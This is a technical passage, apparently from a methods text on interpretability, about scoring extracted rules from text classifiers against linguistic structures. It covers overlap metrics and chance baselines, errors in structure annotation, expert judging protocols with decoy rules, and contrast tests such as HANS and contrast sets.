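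A score also needs a baseline. In DeYoung and colleagues' test, LIME had an AUPRC of 0.544 on a dataset of common-sense questions, lower than the 0.594 that random scores reached. On film reviews, LIME had 0.280 and random scores had 0.259. Random scores get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words that people marked, so the baseline is high when texts are short and annotators mark much of each one. Human agreement gives a rough upper limit. On the film reviews, individual annotators reached an F1 of 0.80 against the majority's marking.

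Precision may also be low because the expert's markings are incomplete. People often stop marking once they have found enough evidence for the label, so any further evidence a method finds lowers its precision. For this reason, DeYoung and colleagues collected complete markings for some of the film reviews.

Even with complete markings, these scores measure plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with human highlights as the common proxy for it. In the ERASER film reviews, a classifier's attention weights matched human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280). But LIME was more faithful when tested by removing the words each method ranked highest. This lowered the classifier's probability for its predicted label by an average of 0.187 for LIME and 0.129 for attention.

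### Why marked words cannot score a relation

Marking "not" and "funny" in "The film is sad, not funny" does not show whether a classifier combines the two words or responds to each separately. If the expert marks the same two words, both kinds of classifier get an F1 of 1, although only the one that combines the words has learned the relation between them.

One solution is to have experts mark pairs of phrases, as Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) did for natural language inference and fact-checking in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*. Three annotators linked phrases across the two parts of each item and named the relation. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they would link "two women" with "two men" as opposites, and "are running" with "are walking". The dataset has 7,071 items.

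Pairs of phrases are harder to match than words because an extra word at the edge of either phrase prevents an exact match. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues required exact matches for the longer phrases in the inference items, they found that all three annotators had marked only about 24% of the distinct pairs. The figure was about 65% when each phrase only had to share one word with its counterpart. I would report both figures, because the looser criterion may also accept pairs that differ in an important word such as "not".

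Ray Choudhury and colleagues used two baselines to test whether six language models depended on the annotators' pairs of phrases. The first paired two random phrases. The second paired one of the annotators' phrases with a random phrase from the other part of the item. The second is more useful here, because a model that needs only one of the annotators' two phrases should do about as well with it as with the real pair. They conclude that the models rely on pairs consistent with human reasoning.

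For a film review, the investigator could compare links in the same way. If the expert links "not" to "funny" and the extracted rule links "not" to "jokes", the two share a word but no link, so the F1 for links is 0. But most of the extracted rules contain no links. They are conditions that hold for some texts and not others, and there is a more general way to score them.

### When experts supplied a structure

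Like a rule, a structure such as "a negation applies to a positive adjective" holds for some texts and not others. The investigator can list the texts for which the rule holds, list those for which the structure holds, and measure how much the lists overlap. This works even if the rule and the structure share no vocabulary.

*A framework for redescription set construction* (Mihelčić, Džeroski and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from ecology. One condition is that a place's temperature and rainfall in June and July fall within specified ranges, and the other is that polar bears live there. Both conditions hold in 34 places, and their Jaccard index is 0.895. The Jaccard index is the same calculation as intersection over union (IoU), applied to the places (or texts) that two conditions cover.

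Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used it for a model of natural language inference. They recorded the items on which each neuron was active, and searched for a short formula combining words, parts of speech and word overlap that held on nearly the same items. One neuron was active mainly when the premise and hypothesis shared most of their words. Neurons that matched a formula more closely tended to be active on items where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60), so a high match is not necessarily a sign of a good model. Mu and Andreas attribute the correlation to the formulas being too simple for the reasoning the task requires.

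A new invented collection for the film-review classifier contains 1,000 reviews. They are longer than those in the earlier example, so "not" often occurs without negating a positive adjective, and the two conditions give different results far more often.

| | Negated positive adjective | No negated positive adjective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "not" | 80 | 170 | 250 |
| Does not contain "not" | 20 | 730 | 750 |
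| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the rule's texts that have the structure, 80/250 = 0.32. Recall is the share of the structure's texts on which the rule holds, 80/100 = 0.80. The Jaccard index is

$$J = \frac{80}{250 + 100 - 80} = \frac{80}{270} \approx 0.30$$

Precision is low because most reviews with "not" lack the structure, and recall is high because most reviews with the structure contain "not".

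### Too general and too specific

A rule is too general if it holds on every text that has the structure and also on others. It is too specific if it holds only on texts that have the structure but misses some of them. If R is the set of texts on which the rule holds and S is the set of texts that have the structure, the rule is too general when S ⊂ R and too specific when R ⊂ S. The *not* rule strictly fits neither definition, though it is nearly too general, because it misses the 20 reviews with negations such as "never funny".

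The table compares this rule with other invented rules for the same 1,000 reviews. Raw agreement is the share of reviews on which the rule and the structure both hold or both fail. The next part explains kappa.

| The rule holds if the review... | Reviews | Shared with structure | Precision | Recall | Jaccard | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "not funny" | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
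| contains "not" | 250 | 80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| contains any negation word | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| exists (always true) | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| (never true) | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Precision alone would favour the overly specific rule, and recall alone cannot distinguish "any negation word" from a rule that is always true. Raw agreement is even worse, since it ranks the rule that never holds above the *not* rule because 900 of the 1,000 reviews lack the structure.

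Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures. They took descriptions that fitted a neuron well and made them too specific, by randomly removing half of the inputs they applied to, or too general, by doubling the number with random inputs. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. F1, IOU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC did so more than 90% of the time. When inputs were removed, raw agreement fell for only 24% of the neurons, mainly because it performs badly when a concept is rare.

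Papers can compute precision and recall in opposite directions, so the direction needs checking before their figures are compared. Oikarinen and colleagues measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity, so their recall is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the description covers. With the *not* rule in place of the neuron and the structure as the description, their recall is 0.32 and their precision is 0.80. The Jaccard index, F1 and kappa are the same in both directions.

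### How much overlap is chance?

Two unrelated conditions will also overlap somewhat. If 250 reviews contain "not", 100 have the structure and the two are independent, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{250 \times 100}{1{,}000} = 25$$

The actual overlap of 80 gives a Jaccard index of 0.30, while an overlap of 25 would give 0.08. This indicates a real but moderate association.

Cohen's kappa makes this correction for raw agreement. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, it is

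$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The *not* rule and the structure agree on 80 + 730 reviews, so p_o is 0.81. By chance, both would hold on 0.25 × 0.10 of the reviews and both would fail on 0.75 × 0.90, so p_e is 0.025 + 0.675 = 0.70. Kappa is therefore 0.11/0.30, or 0.37, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means a perfect match.

Chance raises the score most when both conditions hold on many texts. If two independent conditions each hold on 10% of texts, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.05, but if each holds on 90%, it is about 0.82. Mihelčić and colleagues warn that overlaps between such broad descriptions tend to be high and uninformative. A likely case is a neuron whose role Mu and Andreas call "unclear", which scored 0.586, while the neuron that responded to shared words scored 0.118. The unclear neuron's formula required a noun in the premise and excluded the words "sleeping",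 "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis, a condition that must hold for most items in the collection.

Mihelčić and colleagues also calculate how likely two random conditions with the same coverage as the observed pair are to overlap at least as much. For the *not* rule, this probability is far below one in a billion. They call the test optimistic because it assumes that every item is equally likely to fall under a condition. Film reviews violate this assumption because longer reviews are more likely to contain "not" and negated adjectives.

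Suppose that half of the reviews are long. The word "not" occurs in 40% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones, and the structure occurs in 16% and 4%. The totals are still 250 and 100. If word and structure are independent within each group, the expected overlap is

$$500 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 + 500 \times 0.10 \times 0.04 = 34$$

Length alone has raised the chance overlap from 25 to 34.

A better baseline consists of random rules that hold on about as many texts as the rule under test. One can collect other words that occur in roughly 250 reviews, such as "but" or "really", and score the rule "contains 'but'" and its equivalents against the structure. These rules also hold more often in long reviews, so they include the effect of length, whereas random sets of 250 reviews would only reproduce the figure of 25. If 200 such rules overlap with the structure in 34 reviews on average and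 none in more than 60, an overlap of 80 is good evidence of a specific link between "not" and the structure.

The random rules must go through the same selection as the real one. Mu and Andreas's scores for the language model kept rising as they allowed longer formulas, even beyond 30 terms, so a long formula should be compared with the best long formulas for a random set of texts. Gao and colleagues used a similar control for fidelity. Their rules with the 16 highest-ranked variables scored 20.6 percentage points above the median for 100 random orderings of the candidates. Low scores also need caution, because a search may miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual step-by-step search does not guarantee the best match.

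### Where the word and the structure part

The scores for the 1,000 reviews measure how similar the two conditions are. They do not depend on the classifier's answers, so the classifier could follow either condition or something else. The informative reviews are those on which only one condition holds. Suppose the classifier answers as follows.

| Reviews with... | Number | Labelled "negative" | Share |
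|---|---|---|---|
| "not" but no negated positive adjective | 170 | 119 | 70% |
| a negated positive adjective but no "not" | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| neither | 730 | 292 | 40% |

The word on its own goes with a rise of 30 points over the reviews with neither. Ravuru and Srivastava use a two-proportion z-test for comparisons of this kind in their screening step. It divides the difference between two shares by the size of difference that one would expect from chance:

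$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where p is the share in both groups together. Here z is 7.1, and anything above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level if the investigator expected a rise. This suggests that the classifier relies on "not", although reviews with "not" may also contain more complaints of other kinds. Even so, "not" can't be the whole rule, since the classifier labels 40% of the reviews with neither condition "negative" and 30% of those with only "not" "positive".

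For the structure without the word, the rise is 5 points and z is 0.45, but the sample is too small to show whether the classifier ignores the structure. With 9 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 26% to 66%, so the structure might have no effect or might raise the share by 20 points or more. If the true share were 60%, a sample of 20 would fail to give a significant result about four times in ten, and the investigator would need around 40 such reviews for an 80% chance of a significant result. When a collection contains too few, the investigator can write sentences that have the structure without the word.

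If the classifier labels many more than 70% of the 80 reviews that meet both conditions "negative", the structure may add to the effect of the word. But a reviewer who calls the jokes "not funny" probably has other complaints that could also lead to that label, so this comparison is less reliable.

If the results for the 170 and the 20 reviews had shown the opposite pattern, with 45% "negative" for the word alone and 70% for the structure alone, the Jaccard index would still be 0.30 and kappa 0.37. Reporting only the match score therefore leaves out the evidence that bears most directly on the classifier.

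### Errors in marking the structure

The example assumes that the investigator knows which reviews have the structure. In practice, a program usually labels most of the reviews, and its errors affect every cell of the table.

*InterView-C* (2026) tested models that find negation words in German interviews and mark the words each negation covers, called its scope. Most of the models trained on other material found at most 76% of the negation words, with a precision of up to 0.94. Scopes were harder to identify, and even the best of these models, when it was given the negation word, marked exactly the right words in 27% of cases. Its scopes were too short on average.

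Random errors in detecting the structure lower the match score. Suppose a program finds 76 of the 100 reviews with the structure and wrongly marks 5 others, and its errors are unrelated to the word "not". The Jaccard index then falls from 0.30 to about 0.23.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can raise the match. In the interview data, 26 of the 38 negation words were the German words for "not" and "never", and all the models found almost every one of these, so their misses fell mostly on rarer expressions. Suppose the program for the film reviews finds all 80 cases with "not" but misses 15 of the 20 without it. Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.94 and kappa from 0.37 to 0.40. The *not* rule seems to match the structure better, but only 5 of the 20 reviews that could show the difference between the rule and the structure are left.

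The match score depends on whether the program marks the right texts, and a program with accurate totals may still mark the wrong ones. *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020) compared automatic with manual parses of learners' English and found a correlation of 0.998 between the frequencies of different error types, but this does not show that the individual texts were marked correctly. Ungrammatical writing seems to be a fairly small problem. *Universal Dependencies for Learner English* (2016) found that grammatical errors had a negative but limited effect on parsing.

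A simple check is to repeat the scoring with a second parser. *Syntactic Language Change in English and German* (2024) did something similar, calculating 15 syntactic measures from the output of several parsers. But two parsers may miss the same unusual negations, so an expert should also annotate a sample, preferably from the plain text rather than by correcting a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found that annotators who correct a parser's output tend to keep its analyses, which makes the parser look more accurate than it is.

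The investigator can then use the sample to correct the counts. Suppose the program marked 85 reviews, and an expert annotates 200 of the 1,000 at random and finds 3 that the program missed. Each sampled review represents five, so the corrected total is 85 + 3 × 5 = 100. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) develops this idea into a general method that does not require the automatic labels to be accurate, as long as the investigator knows each text's probability of being sampled. These probabilities can differ. For the *not* rule, it makes sense to sample reviews without "not" at a higher rate, since a few missed negations there can change the result most.

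## Asking experts to judge the rules

Overlap scores can only compare a rule with annotated structures. A linguist may also recognise a structure that no treebank marks, or notice that a rule overlaps with a structure for the wrong reason. But people also find patterns in meaningless material, so an investigator has to ask the question in a way that exposes such mistakes. The most complete protocol comes from AUTOLEX, a program that Chaudhary and colleagues use to look for grammatical rules in treebanks.

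### A grammatical question as a classification task

AUTOLEX starts from a question such as "When does a Spanish adjective come before its noun?" Each adjective-noun pair in the treebank becomes an example labelled "before" or "after". The program describes each pair by its grammatical annotation (in SUD), the dictionary forms of its words, and groups of words with similar meanings. It then trains a decision tree, which uses successive yes-or-no questions to divide the examples into final groups called leaves. The answers leading to a leaf form a rule's condition, and the majority label in the leaf is the rule's prediction.

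A small leaf can have a majority by accident. AUTOLEX therefore uses a chi-squared test to compare each leaf with an even split. For a leaf with *a* examples of "before" and *b* of "after", the formula comes down to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

A leaf with 6 examples of one class and 4 of another has a chi-squared value of 0.4, and a leaf with 600 and 400 has a value of 40, although the majority is 60% in both. Chaudhary and colleagues set the threshold at p = 0.01, which requires a value of about 6.63. They label any leaf below this "cannot decide" and take no rule from it.

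An even split is a lenient standard. The more common order accounts for 68% of the Spanish test examples, so a large leaf with the same 68% would pass even if its condition had no effect on the order. When adapting the test to a text classifier, it would be better to compare each leaf with the overall label shares.

### The expert answers first

Before seeing any rules, experts describe the grammar in their own words, sometimes as briefly as "for questions or when giving emphasis to a subject" (for Greek subjects that follow the verb). The interface then shows them each extracted rule with up to ten examples that follow it and up to ten that meet its condition but break it. The experts answer three questions about each rule.

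1. Do the examples show a precise rule of the language, one that is too specific, one that is too general, or none at all? The expert can also reply that parsing errors make the examples impossible to judge.
2. Does the rule match her earlier answer exactly, roughly or not at all? If it does not match, did she know the construction anyway?
3. Do the features in the rule's condition describe the examples correctly? If not, she can suggest better ones.

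The third question matters because a rule's condition can be a poor description of a real pattern in the examples. Chaudhary and colleagues distinguish five types of rule, which the table lists using the researchers' labels.

| Type | Rule | Spanish example | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "valid" | The adjective is an ordinal, so it comes before the noun | *primeras grabaciones* ("early recordings") | Condition and prediction are both right |
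| "valid, not informative" | The adjective belongs to the group *con, como, no, más, lo*, so it comes before | *un nuevo disco* ("a new album") | The examples have something in common, but the listed words do not describe it |
| "valid, too general" | The adjective is not an ordinal, so it comes after | *una unión solemnizada* ("a solemnised union") | *Una gran variedad* is an exception |
| "valid, too specific" | The adjective is *numeroso*, so it comes before | *numerosas lenguas* ("numerous languages") | Other words of quantity do the same, as in *varios libros* ("several books") |
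| "invalid" | The noun is joined to another by "and", so the adjective comes after | *colapso de divisa e inflación masiva* ("currency collapse and massive inflation") | The "and" has nothing to do with the order |

The uninformative rule comes from the groups of similar words. Adding these groups to the other features made the Spanish tree about 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but a linguist may be unable to say what the words in a group have in common.

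### How many rules the experts accepted

One expert judged 29 rules for English, and another judged 161 for Greek, of which 115 concerned case endings. Each accepted about 80% as valid. About 40% of the valid rules were too general or too specific, so only about half of all the rules were precise. The experts found the conditions readable and informative in 69% of the valid rules for Greek and 58% of those for English.

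The English expert had not been aware of seven of the rules. One is that adjectives can follow words like *something* and *nothing*, and another covers the form *him* in "Give him a call". Any speaker of English knows these patterns, and language courses teach the first, so "not aware" probably means that the expert had never put the rules into words. A rule should therefore not lose credit just because the expert did not mention it beforehand.

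The 80% is hard to interpret because both experts were co-authors of the paper and the protocol did not mix in any false rules, so nobody knows how many false rules they would have accepted. The experts also judged few rules. If one treats these as a random sample of what AUTOLEX would find, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid rules is about 62% to 90% for English and 73% to 86% for Greek. These intervals do not account for how another expert might have judged the same rules.

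A rule that holds in one collection of texts can also fail in another. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a tree for subject-verb order on a French treebank in which only 1.7% of the examples were questions. It was more than 90% accurate on most other French treebanks, but only 28% on one that consisted entirely of questions. The interface takes its examples from the training texts, so an expert who relies on them could easily miss this failure.

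The hardest test was Hmong Daw, a threatened language variety with about a million speakers. No treebank existed, so the team collected sentences from an internet discussion group and analysed them with a parser trained on Vietnamese, Chinese and English. AUTOLEX found the usual word order for every relation the team tested, but a linguist who studies Hmong judged only 5 of 30 rules to be precise (17%, interval 7% to 34%). Many of the others were hard to judge because their examples contained parsing errors or English text. One rule surprised her because it picked out numerals without a classifier, a word normally required between number and noun.

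### From a language to a classifier

AUTOLEX's decision trees model a language, using labels taken from the sentences themselves. They do not explain a separate black-box classifier. To use the protocol on the film-review classifier, the investigator would replace "before" and "after" with the classifier's predicted labels and fit the tree to those.

An invalid rule in AUTOLEX is a mistake, because the program was supposed to find the grammar. The *Spielberg* rule, however, could accurately describe the film-review classifier even if a linguist calls it invalid. She would then be confirming that the classifier has learned something other than language. She cannot tell from the rule whether the classifier uses it, so the edit tests are needed to check that.

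The protocol also needs a fourth question, on whether the structure is relevant to the label. Linguists may recognise irrelevant structures, such as formal wording in a review. AUTOLEX does not need this question because it predicts the grammar itself.

### Experts who edit the rules

Other researchers have let experts change learned rules as well as judge them. *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification* (Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues, 2020) presents RuleNN, a neural network that learns rules about verbs and the words that go with them. One task was to find sentences in business contracts about communication between the parties. A typical rule requires a verb such as *inform* or *transmit* that acts on a *notice*, as in "Notices may be transmitted electronically".

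RuleNN learned 188 rules for this label from 28,174 sentences in IBM contracts. Four data scientists then had about half an hour to select the rules they trusted, and could add or remove conditions. They used HEIDL, an interface designed for this purpose (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, *HEIDL*, 2019). It shows up to four sentences that a rule labels correctly and up to four that it labels wrongly, and recalculates the scores after every change. Each data scientist kept five to eight rules.

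One learned rule required the future tense because many of the training sentences used it ("Notices … will be made"). The participants removed this condition because present-tense sentences can also be about communication. The rule then found 5% more of the relevant sentences, and its precision stayed at about 75%.

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) reports individual scores and also includes two engineers who wrote rules without seeing the learned ones. The test set had 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts.

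| Rules or model | F1 on the test contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 learned rules, with weights | 0.67 |
| Engineer with over ten years' experience, no learned rules | 0.56 |
| All four participants' rules combined | 0.55 |
| Best participant | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.36–0.44 |
| Best learned rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Average participant | 0.32 |
| Engineer as experienced as the participants, no learned rules | 0.22 |
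| Weakest participant | 0.11 |

The three papers report such similar numbers that they seem to describe the same four people, so they should count as one small study. It shows that a handful of readable rules can beat the LSTM, but the complete weighted set still scored highest, so it does not show that editing made the learned rules more accurate overall. Yang and colleagues wanted to replace the weighted set because people find weighted rules hard to interpret.

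The average F1 rose from 0.32 for one participant's rules to 0.52 for three participants' rules combined, but most of this rise came from a single person. Every group of three that included the best participant scored 0.55, exactly what she scored alone, and the group without her scored 0.42. That last score is slight evidence that combining rules helps, because none of the group's three members scored above 0.39 alone.

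The weakest participant's rules had an F1 of 0.78 on the training sentences, which the interface displayed throughout, but only 0.11 on the test contracts. She had never worked with this label before, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she chose rules by their training scores. Another participant said, "To me trust is numbers!" Experts comparing rules with linguistic structures should therefore give their verdict before they see any scores.

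The study also included a check that others could easily copy. Before the main task, all six engineers explained ten rules in plain English, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with those of the most experienced engineer. Two participants averaged 5 and three others scored above 4. Such a check would catch a linguist who reads "¬funny" as "not funny", or the variable *bad* as the word "bad". *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), which studied displays that colour words by importance, similarly points out that people can misread an explanation even when it is entirely faithful.

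An edited rule no longer describes the classifier it came from. RuleNN had learned the future-tense condition, and the version without it reflects what the participants know about contracts. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) also uses expert feedback on automatically extracted rules to train a better classifier. Anyone who wants to understand an existing classifier should record the expert's judgement of the original rule and keep any improved version separate.

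### Patterns in random sentences

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how readily people find patterns. They took the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and had two annotators decide separately whether at least three of them had something in common. For comparison, the annotators also judged sentences that scored highest on a random combination of neurons, and sentences drawn at random. They were not told which kind they were judging.

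| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 individual judgements of the random sets, so a single judge could be expected to report a false pattern about a third of the time. Requiring both annotators to agree reduced this rate to 14%, but for neurons it reduced the rate only from 84% to 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues think some of the remaining patterns reflect topics that run through a whole collection.

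The random combinations looked just as meaningful as the neurons because BERT represents similar sentences by similar numbers, so the ten highest-scoring sentences for almost any combination will resemble one another. The annotators saw a real similarity, but it did not show what the neuron or combination responded to in general. One neuron seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora. On Wikipedia its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that a convincing description could not distinguish a neuron from a random combination in this experiment.

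Automatic descriptions have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes a description of a component from a language model whose weights were random except in its word representations. The description refers to common words for a person's "state, feelings, actions or possessions" and lists *enjoy*, *talent* and *despair*, among others. All five example texts contain *weary*, which is not on the list. A study that replaced the linguists with a language model would therefore still need controls.

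It is also risky to assume how often people will be right by chance. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. With random explanations they should have been right half the time, but they were right 54.8% of the time, and 60.2% on the sparser data. The models were shown in random order, so a habit of choosing the one on the left cannot explain this.

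### Longer rules and higher percentages

How an interface presents a rule can also affect the verdict. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected almost 3,000 judgements from 390 crowd workers. In the first experiment, the workers saw a short and a long rule that covered similar numbers of cases, and said which was more plausible. They tended to prefer the longer rule for poisonous mushrooms (rank correlation 0.37, where 0 means no relation) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no clear difference for traffic accidents or film ratings.

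Some workers may have misunderstood "and", since "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups rather than the people who belong to both. When Fürnkranz and colleagues admitted only workers who had passed test questions about this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The workers were lay people judging subjects they knew little about, so linguists may be less influenced by length. Still, some of the negation rule's appeal could come from its being longer and more detailed than the *not* rule.

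In another experiment, the workers saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. One pair consisted of these two rules:

- English-language films get bad ratings (518 of 995 films, or 52%).
- English-language films released in 2010 get bad ratings (29 of 55 films, or 53%).

The second percentage is slightly higher but much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 65%, compared with 49% to 55% for the first. Across all the pairs, workers favoured the rule with the higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24) but ignored the number of films.

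*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) recommends giving counts instead of percentages, because psychologists have found that people make fewer mistakes with counts. But the workers in the film experiment had both counts and percentages, and still ignored the sample size. Showing the interval as well seems sensible, though neither paper tests it.

Kliegr and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing sequences of their own. Many tried sequences such as 3, 5, 7, which fit the rule they had in mind but also fit the true one, "any ascending sequence". A linguist who suspects that the classifier has learned the negation rule can make the same mistake by looking only at reviews like "The jokes are not funny", which also fit the *not* rule. She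 also needs to see reviews like "There is not a dull minute" and "The jokes are never funny".

### A judging session for the film-review classifier

Suppose the investigator has extracted 20 rules from the film-review classifier and wants linguists to judge them. She could proceed as follows.

1. Recruit at least three linguists who took no part in extracting the rules, and have each of them write down which constructions make a film review negative or positive.
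2. Prepare 20 decoys, which are random rules with the same number of conditions as the real ones and about the same coverage. Remove any that happen to make sense. "The review contains 'but'" would be a poor decoy, because a contrast often does affect the verdict.
3. Mix the rules with the decoys and do not tell the linguists which is which.
4. Show equal numbers of reviews that follow each rule and that break it, taken from two collections. Add a few reviews that meet the condition but lack the structure it resembles, and a few with the structure that do not meet the condition.
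5. Have each linguist explain the rule in her own words and then answer AUTOLEX's three questions and the one about relevance, without consulting the others.
6. Reveal the scores only after she has answered, and record any change of mind separately.

Suppose that one linguist recognises a linguistic structure in 14 of the 20 real rules (70%) and in 6 of the 20 decoys (30%). If she always recognises a structure that is there, and otherwise accepts real rules as often as decoys, the share of real rules that correspond to a structure is

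$$s = \frac{a - d}{1 - d} = \frac{0.70 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.57$$

where *a* is her acceptance rate for real rules and *d* her rate for decoys. Without the decoys, the investigator would have reported 70%.

The difference between the two rates is 40 percentage points, but this estimate is still rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 68. With 80 rules and 80 decoys, the same rates would give an interval from 26 to 54.

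Having this one linguist judge more rules only makes the estimate for her more precise. To find out how much the result depends on her, the investigator has to compare the three linguists' answers, for example by calculating Cohen's kappa for each pair. If the linguists disagree, as the developers who judged DISCO's rules did, they can discuss the disputed rules, but the investigator should also report their original answers.

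## Testing with sentences that separate the structure from the cue

The *not* rule and the negation rule predict different labels for a sentence such as "There is not a dull minute", so the classifier's label is direct evidence of which rule it follows. Real reviews may contain few such sentences, but investigators can write as many as they need.

A single sentence proves little, since a classifier that labels everything positive would also get "not a dull minute" right. The test needs some sentences whose correct label is positive and some whose correct label is negative. It also needs sentences for which the structural rule and the cue-based rule give the same label, to show how the classifier handles sentences of this kind when relying on the cue would not cause an error.

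### Syntax against word overlap

The best-known test of this kind is HANS, a set of 30,000 constructed items for natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. MNLI's training data has 2,158 items that support this shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation, without giving up the one about overlap.

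In HANS, every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise. The hypothesis may rearrange the premise's words, repeat an unbroken stretch of it, or repeat a complete grammatical unit such as a clause. Each of these three types has 5,000 items where the premise entails the hypothesis and 5,000 where it does not. The percentages are BERT's accuracy in 2019.

| The hypothesis repeats | Entailment | BERT | No entailment | BERT |
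|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in another order | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95% | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | 99% | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 4% |
| A complete unit | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | 98% | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 16% |

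Guessing would give 50% in every cell, and BERT scored 84% on MNLI. Three older models scored at most 11% on any kind of non-entailment. BERT's few successes there came from particular sentence types. It got about half the items right when the hypothesis repeated a clause introduced by a word like "if" or "unless", but none when the hypothesis swapped subject and object.

These scores are old, but BERT and its successor RoBERTa are still common in research. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported HANS scores of 52% for BERT and 74% for RoBERTa as baselines for their attempts to remove shortcuts. A classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, so the overall score is hard to interpret without the breakdown. Accuracy on the items without entailment, in per cent, was as follows.

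| | Other order | Unbroken stretch | Complete unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT, after the most effective retraining | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |

RoBERTa usually detects a change in word order but still accepts most of the misleading stretches. Results also vary widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. With one of the retraining methods, three copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting point scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the reordered items. A result on such a test therefore applies to the copy tested, and another copy may behave quite differently.

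### Altering real texts

HANS sentences are generated from templates and sound formulaic. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, started from real test items instead. For ten datasets, researchers who knew the task well, often the dataset's creators, made small changes to these items that usually changed the correct label. The original and its variants form a contrast set. By contrast, the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava used to confirm a cue remove the cue and keep the label.

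One negative review complains about a film by a director named Park. In the altered version, "gags are copious" becomes "gags are hilarious", and a film that failed to connect with its audience now "creates a deep connection". Both versions mention Park and his ambition, so a classifier that relied on his name would give them the same label.

Accuracy on the altered items alone can miss this. A classifier that always gives both versions the same label will get one of them right every time. Gardner and colleagues therefore report the contrast consistency:

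$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{number of sets in which the classifier labels every item correctly}}{\text{number of sets}}$$

BERT labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews correctly and 84.2% of the altered ones. It labelled both reviews correctly in 77.8% of the 488 pairs, a measure called consistency. Its error rates of 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the altered reviews add up to almost exactly the 22.2% of pairs it failed, so there were hardly any pairs in which it got both labels wrong. In nearly every failed pair, BERT must therefore have kept the same label when the verdict changed.

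A parser, the kind of program an investigator may rely on to find linguistic structures, was much less consistent. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs, while guessing at random between the two attachments would get both right in 25%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly chose the attachment from the neighbouring words and ignored the content of the phrase.

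Tossing a coin to choose between two labels would get all k items in a set right with probability 0.5^k, or about 3% for five items, so consistency scores are comparable only between sets of similar size.

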